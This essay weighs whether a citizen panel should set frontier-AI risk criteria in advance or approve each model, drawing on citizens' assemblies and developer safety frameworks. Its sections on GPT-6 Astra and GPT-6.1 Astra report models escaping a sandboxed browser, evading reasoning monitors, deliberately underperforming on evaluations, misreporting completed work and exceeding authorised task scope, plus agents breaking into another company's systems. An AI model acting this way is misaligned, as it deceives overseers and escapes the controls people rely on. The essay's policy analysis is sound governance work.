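# Should a citizen panel set AI risk limits in advance or approve each frontier model?

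## What citizen panels are and what they could decide about frontier AI

A sortition panel is a group of citizens, chosen by lottery and usually balanced by age, sex, region and education, who hear evidence and deliberate before they decide. Governments have used such panels on electoral law, abortion, city planning and climate policy. Some researchers and campaigners now want to give one a say over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. If such a panel were permanent, with rotating members and real power, someone would have to decide whether it sets conditions before any particular model comes up or judges models one at a time.

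Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which writes software and answers scientific questions better than any model on sale. In the company's tests, Heron also gives a chemistry graduate useful help towards making a nerve agent, which earlier models did not. A filter on the planned public version blocks most of those answers.

If the panel sets criteria in advance, it met long before Heron. It set conditions of the form "if a model does X, then Y must happen", and one of them covers this case. If a model gives real help towards a chemical weapon, the developer may not release it until an independent verifier has confirmed that the safeguards hold. An independent verifier is an outside organisation, licensed or registered by the government, that assesses a developer's safety measures. The verifier does the testing. The panel never reviews Heron, and its members may first learn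 of the model from the news.

With case-by-case approval, the company applies for permission to release Heron. The panel hears from the company, outside testers and critics, asks how much "most" is, and then approves the release, rejects it, or approves it with conditions. The company must apply again for its next model.

Category approval lies between the two, because one decision covers every later case of the same kind. A year earlier, the panel might have approved the release of any general assistant below a stated level of skill in chemistry. Officials find that Heron does not fit that category and send the company to the panel to ask for a new one. If the panel approves it, a rival can release a similar model the following month without applying.

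Another option is to leave all of these decisions to ministers, regulators and experts. No standing citizen panel is known to have such powers over frontier AI, so anyone comparing the designs has to reason from panels on other subjects and from the regulation of other technologies.

### How a panel works: the French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Emmanuel Macron had promised it after the Yellow Vest protests, which a planned carbon tax rise had helped to set off. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who were among the researchers allowed to observe it, describe it in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* as the largest experiment with a climate assembly up to that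 time. They put its final cost at €6.7 million, against an initial budget of €4.5 million.

To select members for the Citizens' Convention on Climate, a polling firm randomly generated more than 300,000 telephone numbers, 85% of them mobile, according to the convention's *Presentation File* (2020). Callers reached 11,400 people and asked about their circumstances and willingness to take part. From those who said yes, the organisers picked 190 to fill quotas for gender, age, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. The convention called up 178 of them, although its nominal membership was 150; 104 people attended every session and another 56 attended some. Members received €84 a day, plus extra money for childcare and lost income.

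The lottery did not remove self-selection. People could decline, and the quotas did not cover views on climate, so the members were more worried about the environment and more trusting of other people than the French public was. A panel on AI would presumably attract people interested in AI.

The members met for seven three-day sessions. They divided by lot into five groups, on housing, work, transport, food and consumption, and heard between 120 and 140 outside contributors (the convention's own file gives both figures). Professional facilitators ran the discussions so that confident speakers did not take all the time. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled the members' proposals, 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six lawyers put them into legal form. The members then revised the reworked text at the next session.

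A governance committee chaired by two think-tank directors set the agenda. It divided the work according to how people use energy, which left energy supply, and nuclear power in particular, largely out of the discussion. The members did push back and took the carbon tax off the agenda. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies heavily framed the debate but left the citizens free to choose within it. A panel on frontier models would need a similar committee to choose which witnesses and test results members see. Its influence would probably be greater than the French committee's, since most people arrive with some experience of heating a house but none of evaluating a model.

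At the final session the members voted on 44 blocks of measures by simple majority. They passed 43, containing 149 measures, nearly all with between 85% and 100% of the vote, and rejected one, which would have cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. The narrowest vote in favour, 60%, was for a lower speed limit on motorways. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, favours decisions that a supermajority can support, and a two-thirds rule would have stopped the speed limit. If a panel had to approve each AI model by two-thirds, a failed vote would block the model's release. If the panel instead set criteria in advance, a failed vote would leave no criterion in place, and the model would be released.

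The convention was weakest on numbers. The technical advisers rated the effect of each block on emissions only as low, medium or high, and the members received these ratings days before the final vote. Nobody had estimated the combined effect of the measures, although the convention's purpose was to meet the 40% target. A panel that wanted to keep the total risk from AI under a limit would need that kind of combined estimate.

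Other panels are mostly smaller and shorter. The United Kingdom's 2020 climate assembly had 108 members, four months and a budget of £520,000, according to a comparison by the Carnegie Endowment (2020). The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* sets a minimum of four full days in person for panels meant to produce informed recommendations. DemocracyNext reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 panels of various kinds by November 2021. Most were single projects, but some are permanent. East Belgium's standing body, for example, has 24 members, according to *Catching the deliberative wave*, a summary of the OECD's work on a German site about citizens' assemblies.

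### The moments at which someone decides about a model

Heron came before the panel at the point of release, but developers make choices about a model both before and after that. In order, they are these:

1. Starting a training run. The developer commits a large number of computers, often for months, to fitting a new model to data. The model is still only a plan.
2. Continuing the run. Developers save copies of the model along the way and can test them. They may stop, extend the run, or go on to the later phases in which the model learns to follow instructions and use tools.
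3. Internal deployment. The developer's own staff and systems use the model, for instance to write code, before or without any release.
4. Limited release. A few partners get access, such as security firms or outside testers.
5. General release. The public can use the model through an app or a programming interface, or can download the model itself, in which case the developer cannot take it back.
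6. Later changes. The developer puts out a new version, loosens a filter, connects the model to new tools, or repairs a safeguard that someone has found a way round.

In real projects, internal use can begin before training ends, and some models never get past the third or fourth step. Any of the designs could in principle apply at any of the six steps, though some combinations make more sense than others.

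At present the developer decides at every one of them, with limited review by governments. The large developers do this under safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In these, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a capability threshold for each (a limit stated as what a model can do) and says which safeguards it will put in place when a model crosses one. The company writes these advance criteria, judges whether its own model has met them, and can rewrite them. A panel that set criteria would therefore take over writing a kind of document that already exists, while a panel that approved cases would take over the final approval of each model.

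In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators lasting access to their systems, much like an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, reply that this cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, so long as the companies engage the evaluators and define their own risk thresholds, which are limits stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. They call for a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments, mainly because each side in a race needs a witness it can believe before it will slow down. Their argument is more about trust between rivals than about the quality of the assembly's decisions. It depends on Washington and Beijing believing such an assembly, and nobody has tried this.

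### Binding and advisory power

A binding decision takes effect without anyone else's agreement. If the panel refuses to approve Heron and the company releases it anyway, the company breaks the law. Advice leaves the final choice with someone else, though a statute may require a minister to respond publicly.

The French convention had something in between, a promise from Macron that had no law behind it and proved weak. He had promised to pass the members' proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. A week after the last session he accepted 146 of the 149 and refused three: the motorway speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. The government then reworked the accepted measures into its own bill. Its impact study estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and France's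 High Council on Climate judged even that too optimistic. When the members met again in February 2021 to rate the government's response out of ten, the scores on the outcome were between two and three. Some of this was protest, since in many of the votes about 20 members gave a zero regardless of how much of the measure had survived. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that a government should commit itself, before the citizens start, to what will happen to their proposals.

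A panel's decisions could also bind only those AI companies that want federal contracts. Frazier (2026) proposes this arrangement in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, with a council of 100 randomly selected citizens serving two-year terms. A panel could instead bind officials. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set in advance the limits within which officials may act in an emergency. The choice between advance criteria and case-by-case approval matters most when a panel's decisions are binding, because a company or a minister can set aside unwelcome advice under either design.

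### What panels on AI have decided so far

Several citizen panels have discussed AI. None of those described here could permit or stop a training run or a release.

In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a small People's Panel on AI in autumn 2023, around the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its members followed the fringe events and wrote recommendations, which nobody was required to adopt.

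A Swiss assembly two years later is much better documented. For the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre and the University of Geneva wrote to 7,000 addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 replies, 177 of them from people willing and able to attend, and chose 40 members from these volunteers by weighted lottery. The volunteers were more likely than respondents as a whole to have degrees (49.2% against 44.0%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (6.8% against 11.2%). The lottery lowered the share of graduates to 37.5% and raised the share on the right to 8.1%. Organisers can therefore correct part of the skew that went uncorrected in the French convention, at least on the traits they measure.

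The 40 members met for four days over two weekends in November 2025. They heard lectures, questioned experts and two members of the national parliament, and narrowed eight clusters of issues to five. They finished with 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses. The members came close to setting criteria in advance when they asked for legislation and an independent audit body to check whether good-practice criteria are met, but they did not write the criteria themselves. Their proposals mention only one AI model project, Switzerland's Apertus, as an example of research that deserves steady funding.

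Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the centre organised the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main lecturer, and members left with a more favourable view of AI than they had at the start. This does little harm in an advisory exercise. If members had been voting on a company's product, either side could have used these facts to attack the result, and the OECD's guidance that an arm's-length team should run a panel would have mattered far more.

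About 150 citizens from all 27 EU member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI as one topic among many. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, The Brussels Times reported in *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps*.

Most plans for further panels would also give them an advisory role. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance, was still holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies lists five options for involving citizens worldwide, ranging from regional panels that feed into summits to an expert body that commissions deliberation from existing assemblies. The option that looks most like a standing institution is a global assembly chosen by lot,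 which would produce consensus reports and try to influence policy.

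## The case for setting criteria in advance

People who want a citizen panel to set criteria in advance usually start from what lay people do well. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that suggested advance limits on emergency action divides AI governance into four tasks: stating what society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing a response in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether the institutions involved acted legitimately.

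The essay gives assemblies the first and last tasks, which are deciding how much risk is acceptable and reviewing conduct afterwards. Deciding on acceptable risk calls for moral argument, and an assembly's slow pace helps with that. The later review applies the same norms to what officials and companies did. Specialists diagnose incidents, because incidents need quick answers, few assembly members would have the knowledge, and sharing the details of a security flaw with a large group could help an attacker. Officials handle emergencies, since an assembly could not meet in time, but they act within limits it set in advance. An assembly might decide, for example, that officials may cut off access to a model for 14 days on their own authority and must go to a court after that.

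Approving a release combines two of the four tasks. To approve Heron, the chemistry-capable model described earlier, members would have to judge whether its filter works, which is close to diagnosis, and whether the remaining risk is worth taking, which is a question of values. Supporters of advance criteria would have the panel settle the question of values once, for all models, and have an independent verifier check the filter. Only some of the objections to lay diagnosis apply here. A release is not an emergency, so a panel could take two months to decide if the company could wait, but the problems of specialised knowledge and secrecy remain.

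Developers' current rules can look technical, but they contain many value judgments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It leaves out the risks of AI persuasion, which OpenAI handles under other policies. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Citizens don't need technical training to disagree with these choices. A panel might set the threshold at hundreds of deaths, bring persuasion back in, or refuse to let a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker.

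### A council that chooses model constitutions

Under Frazier's plan, a council of 100 citizens would set terms in advance, though of a different kind. The members would choose three model constitutions, documents that set out the values and instructions a developer trains its model to follow. Anthropic has one for its Claude models.

As Frazier describes it, members would spend three months learning about AI before their term began. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check the submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained under each one perform. The council would then pick three, which would apply for two years. If advances in AI capabilities made a constitution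 inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments. The next council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

Choosing between finished texts is easier than drafting one, which makes the plan more plausible. But the plan also gives CAISI a lot of influence, because its staff would help to compile the training material, vet the candidates, decide when to recall the members and supply sample wording for changes. The organisers of the French climate convention had less control over the process and still shaped its debate.

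The council would govern how a model behaves but would have no say over its release. A constitution could require Heron to refuse questions about nerve agents, but if the refusals failed one time in ten, the council could not hold the model back. A company willing to give up federal contracts could also ignore the constitution. The plan does offer a way to combine lasting terms with a trigger for revising them. Frazier also advises legislators to target outcomes rather than specific features of models, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). This is sensible advice for anyone writing criteria, because a condition about help towards a chemical weapon still makes sense after developers change how they build models, whereas a condition about size may not.

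### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) works out when it is better to decide the content of a law in advance. He distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what the law required.

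A rule costs more to draft, since the drafters have to think through situations that may never arise. A standard costs more each time someone has to apply it. Call the drafting costs R for the rule and S for the standard, and the costs of applying them to one case r and s. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

R − S < n × (s − r)

That is, the extra drafting cost must be less than the number of cases times the saving per case.

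The two approaches can reasonably be compared by how many days they take panel members. This comparison assumes that writing criteria takes 21 days, as many as the French convention's seven sessions, and that writing a general mandate ("approve models whose benefits justify their risks") takes one. It also assumes that approving a model takes four days, the OECD's minimum for informed recommendations, and that applying the criteria takes the panel no time because a verifier does it. The verifier's work is left out because a panel approving models would need much the same test results. Criteria take 20 more days to write but save four days per model, so the two approaches take equal time at five models, and criteria save time after that.

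With 12 models a year, the totals depend heavily on how well the criteria fit and how long they last:

| Assumption | Panel days with advance criteria | Panel days with case-by-case approval |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fit every model and last all year | 21 | 49 |
| Half the models raise something unforeseen and go to the panel anyway | 45 | 49 |
| Criteria fit, but members must rewrite them from scratch every four months | 63 | 49 |
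| Both problems at once | 87 | 49 |

All the figures except the 21 days and the four are invented, and they probably understate the advantage of advance criteria in one respect, because revising a text usually takes less time than starting again. But the advantage is clearly fragile, because it depends on many similar models and on criteria that last, and neither is guaranteed with frontier AI.

The table also leaves out mistakes. A verifier who applies an outdated criterion could let a dangerous model through without using any panel days, and the harm would far outweigh the time saved. Critics of rules often make a similar complaint, that rules catch too much or too little. Kaplow responds by separating how detailed a rule is from when it is set, a distinction he restates in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A crude rule compares badly with a subtle standard because it is crude,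 not because it was set in advance. Drafters can write a rule that makes the same distinctions as a careful judge if they can foresee which distinctions will matter. It is much less certain that a panel could foresee them for frontier models than that drafters could for road traffic.

Kaplow's comparison is also an imperfect fit for the two panel designs. A court applies a standard after the driver has driven, while a panel would rule on Heron before its release. But by then the company has already paid for the training. If it had known the conditions a year earlier, it could have built a better filter from the start or trained the model on less chemistry data. For a developer that spends heavily on each model, knowing the conditions early may well be worth more than all the panel days in the table.

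### Deciding before anyone knows whose model it is

Members who write criteria in advance do not know which company will meet them first, so they cannot approve a model because it comes from a national champion or block one because they dislike the chief executive. A member who wants to stop foreign models and allow domestic ones has to write that rule openly and defend it to the others. Once a model such as Heron is finished, its developer can bring in hospitals that want to use it and investors who stand to lose money, and the panel would then be weighing identifiable losses against a harm to people nobody can name.

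Supporters say this impartiality gives the public a reason to trust the criteria, and it does seem to be an advantage. It is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects, because so few companies build frontier models that members will often be able to guess whose model is closest to a proposed threshold. Some criteria would also clearly hurt particular companies. A ban on letting the public download models with certain abilities would affect the companies that give their models away like this, and they would fight the draft as hard as they would fight a refusal to approve one of their models.

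The verifier, unlike the panel, knows whose model it is testing and may hope for more work from the same company. If the criteria leave a judgement open, the verifier makes it, under more commercial pressure than the panel faced. Advance criteria are therefore impartial only to the extent that they determine whether a model passes.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

The conditions in developers' own safety frameworks are known as if-then commitments, and they are common enough that a template exists. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote the template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It draws on the European Union's code of practice and existing company policies, and leaves placeholders for a developer to fill in. In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to act on one of its commitments, over the model GPT-6 Astra.

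The commitment concerned what OpenAI calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In the framework's edition of April 2025, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Using tools but without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

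If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

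Events did not follow the text neatly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still paused reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training.

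On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model acts through tools. When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models used.

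OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Among other things, the model had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also said there that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September with its most dangerous abilities restricted. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could have it check code for security flaws but not write attacks, though trusted users in a programme called Daybreak would eventually get more access.

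This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of advance criteria. OpenAI settled the definition 16 months before applying it to Astra, and used the same wording in August 2026. The definition identified a model that deserved attention, and the company slowed down even though this put it at some disadvantage.

It is harder to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, an accident. The threshold led to the controls of 7 August, and OpenAI cites both developments as reasons for its wider slowdown that month. While OpenAI held that Astra might be Critical, smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. By the time it said that Astra was Critical, it also said that the safeguards were sufficient. The company never publicly said both that the model had crossed the threshold and that its protections fell short, so the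 instruction to halt never had a clear test.

### When a model crosses the threshold and still ships

One objection is that a threshold has little value if a company can announce that its model has crossed it and release the model two days later. Some readers had understood the top level, Critical, to mean that development should stop. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, described it as the point at which a developer should not train a model further and should ideally go back to an earlier copy.

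Neither version of OpenAI's framework permanently ruled out releasing a model with Critical abilities, although the original sounded closer to doing so. Under the original, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. But models were scored after safeguards were applied, so the company could release one with very dangerous abilities if it showed that its protections lowered the score to "medium."

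So the release of Astra does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its rule. The problem is the word "sufficiently", because the rule gives no figure for how well the safeguards must work or how sure anyone must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong commentary, likewise says the 2025 edition "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify the level of assurance. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

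Astra shows how much this leaves open, because sensible people could read the evidence and disagree about whether to release it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including automated classifiers and account monitoring, are meant to catch what the refusals miss. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating thoughts in the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards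 were enough.

In Kaplow's terms, the first half of the commitment is a rule and the second half is a standard. OpenAI defined the dangerous ability in advance, but it decided what counted as adequate protection after the model existed, when its own product was waiting for release. If a citizen panel copied this wording, the verifier would end up approving models case by case in the panel's place.

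A panel could avoid case-by-case judgement by attaching a flat prohibition to some thresholds, such as no public release whatever the safeguards. Once tests showed that a model had the ability in question, there would be nothing left to decide. But under such a rule, programmers could not have used Astra to find flaws in their own code, which itself helps protect against attack. The panel could instead state how much risk may remain and how confident the verifier must be, though someone would still have to turn those words into tests. This option keeps more of the benefits, but the more loosely the panel writes the condition, the closer it comes to case-by-case judgement.

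The episode also suggests that criteria may need revision as models approach a threshold. On 18 August, less than two weeks after it first thought Astra might be Critical, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had said in the 2025 edition that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI could start revising at once because it writes its own rules. A citizen panel's criteria would be harder for a company to weaken but also slower to revise, unless the panel had arranged in advance for officials to reconvene it when a model came near a threshold.

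## The case for approving each training run or release

People who favour case-by-case approval want the panel to examine each model itself because they expect any criteria set in advance to run into the same problems OpenAI's framework had with Astra.

### Weighing a finished model

Suppose a rival model, Wren, gives the same help towards a nerve agent as Heron and has an equally unreliable filter. Heron also finds promising drugs that chemists had missed, while Wren is only a slightly better chatbot than those already on sale. Both models would get the same result under a criterion about chemical weapons. A panel that hears both applications could accept some danger from Heron for the sake of the drugs and refuse Wren. Drafters could try to include benefits in the criterion, but they would have to guess a year ahead what a model will be good for and how much danger those benefits would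 justify.

The danger also depends on when a model is released. Blocking the first model with Heron's level of chemistry knowledge might protect many people, but blocking Heron protects few if three companies already sell models with as much. Anthropic already takes this into account. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement. If their argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the report. A supporter of case-by-case approval would ask why the people who run a company should decide how much risk the public bears from its products.

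Anthropic's experience with thresholds also supports case-by-case approval. In a post about the same policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. In cases like this, nobody can tell whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, so someone has to judge the particular model anyway. By 2024, Anthropic had already stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

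These arguments apply better to releases than to training runs. Before a run starts there is no model to examine, so a panel asked to approve the run would be weighing the developer's forecast.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of written thresholds

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could use outside tools even when this was unsafe. The model had also improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi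 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles.

OpenAI's published thresholds did not mention misleading users about completed work or exceeding the authorised scope of a task. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the areas in which the company tracks severe risks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. A second list, of areas that OpenAI is still researching, does not mention these faults either.

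The framework does deal indirectly with misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that only the cybersecurity category triggers the safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards may well have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, since it came after a model that had reached the top cybersecurity level. But Jain attributed the decision to the company's bar for safety and alignment at release, and the press accounts do not mention any threshold. A panel whose criteria copied only OpenAI's tracked categories would have had no reason to stop the model for this fault.

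Now that the fault is known, the panel could add a condition about honesty and scope, as a supporter of advance criteria might propose. But the drafters would still have to decide how many tasks where the model exceeds its scope they would accept in exchange for a given increase in finished tasks, and that is much easier to decide when they can compare two versions of a model. A vaguer condition, such as "the model must report its work honestly", would leave that decision to the verifier.

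The episode is good evidence for examining each finished model before its release, but much weaker evidence for having citizens do it, because OpenAI's own staff found the fault and the company stopped the release without a citizen panel. Lay members could probably have understood the problem, since most people can imagine a contractor who does work nobody asked for and then misdescribes it, but they would have depended on OpenAI for the facts. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the original report did not say which ones.

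OpenAI has since moved further towards case-by-case decisions inside the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases. If a government wanted a panel to approve releases, the panel could take over a decision that is already part of OpenAI's process.

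### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Rules set in advance are useful only if developers still follow them once doing so requires a large sacrifice. Anthropic did not keep its pledge to pause that long.

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause training and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The rules had some effect. Anthropic built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet the requirements for the level it called ASL-3, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

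Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pause pledge. The company gave several reasons:

- Total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold called for joint action.
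- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which calls the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

An executive made the first point more bluntly to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

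Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises delay in two situations. One is when it has an exceptionally capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic will then hold back until it matches them. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. In April 2026 the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

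Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic to the company than this account might suggest. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause.

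Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months of accumulated improvements to six, saying that the shorter interval left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the ground that the relevant threats did not depend much on them. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records four more revisions since February. Two rewrote the threshold for automated AI research, and one rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Each change has a plausible reason, but an outsider often cannot tell whether the company learned something or found the old rule inconvenient.

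A company can also get around a rule by reading it narrowly, as critics have accused OpenAI of doing. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the model's high cybersecurity rating required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

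This may carry over only partly to a citizen panel. If the panel's criteria had the force of law, Anthropic could only lobby for changes. A government afraid of falling behind another country might listen, but lobbying is a slower and more public route.

Case-by-case approval doesn't remove the pressure either. A panel that worries about foreign competition could approve each model on slightly easier terms than the last, and no amended text would reveal the drift. Version 3.0 replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a demand for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, which moved towards judging cases and left the company less tightly bound. The better lesson for supporters of case-by-case approval is that if rules for frontier models keep turning into judgements, the company selling the model should not make those judgements. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that third parties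 would ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, though it doesn't say that these should be lay people.

### Someone to hold to account

If Heron meets criteria the panel set in advance and someone then uses it to make a nerve agent, everyone involved can blame someone else. The panel never saw the model, the verifier applied the criteria as written, and the company met them. With case-by-case approval, the panel votes on a known date and can publish its reasons, so the public knows which body examined the model and accepted the risk.

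It is less clear what the public could do about it. Voters can't remove people chosen by lot, and many members will have finished their terms before any harm appears. AIRA, a design drawn up at Yale for a global Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, includes the reply that members who must reason in public are accountable in a more important sense than politicians who face elections. That seems too generous, because public reasons let others criticise a decision and perhaps reverse it, but put no personal pressure on someone who will never stand for office. An elected body that had to confirm the panel's decisions would supply some of that pressure, but it would also make the panel less independent.

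### Who has asked for lay decisions

Few people who want lay citizens to govern AI have asked for a vote on each model. The People's Panel on AI, a small British panel held in 2023, compared citizen involvement with jury service, though that comparison does not settle whether citizens should vote on every release. Jurors hear evidence from both sides about one case, and their verdict is binding. They apply law that a legislature or earlier courts have made and that a judge explains to them. The comparison therefore fits best if someone else writes the criteria and the panel applies them to each model. A panel with only a general mandate to approve models whose benefits justify their risks would have a harder job than a jury. Jurors also decide what has already happened, whereas a panel would have to predict what people will do with a model.

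In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, an essay in Fortune, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) start from a proposal for case-by-case approval. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus had both told Congress that AI needed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs one at a time. Landemore, Sorota and Tang complain that neither man mentioned the public, but they do not propose that citizens approve models. They imagine a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies that would write policies for their regions. Both tasks are much closer to setting criteria in advance.

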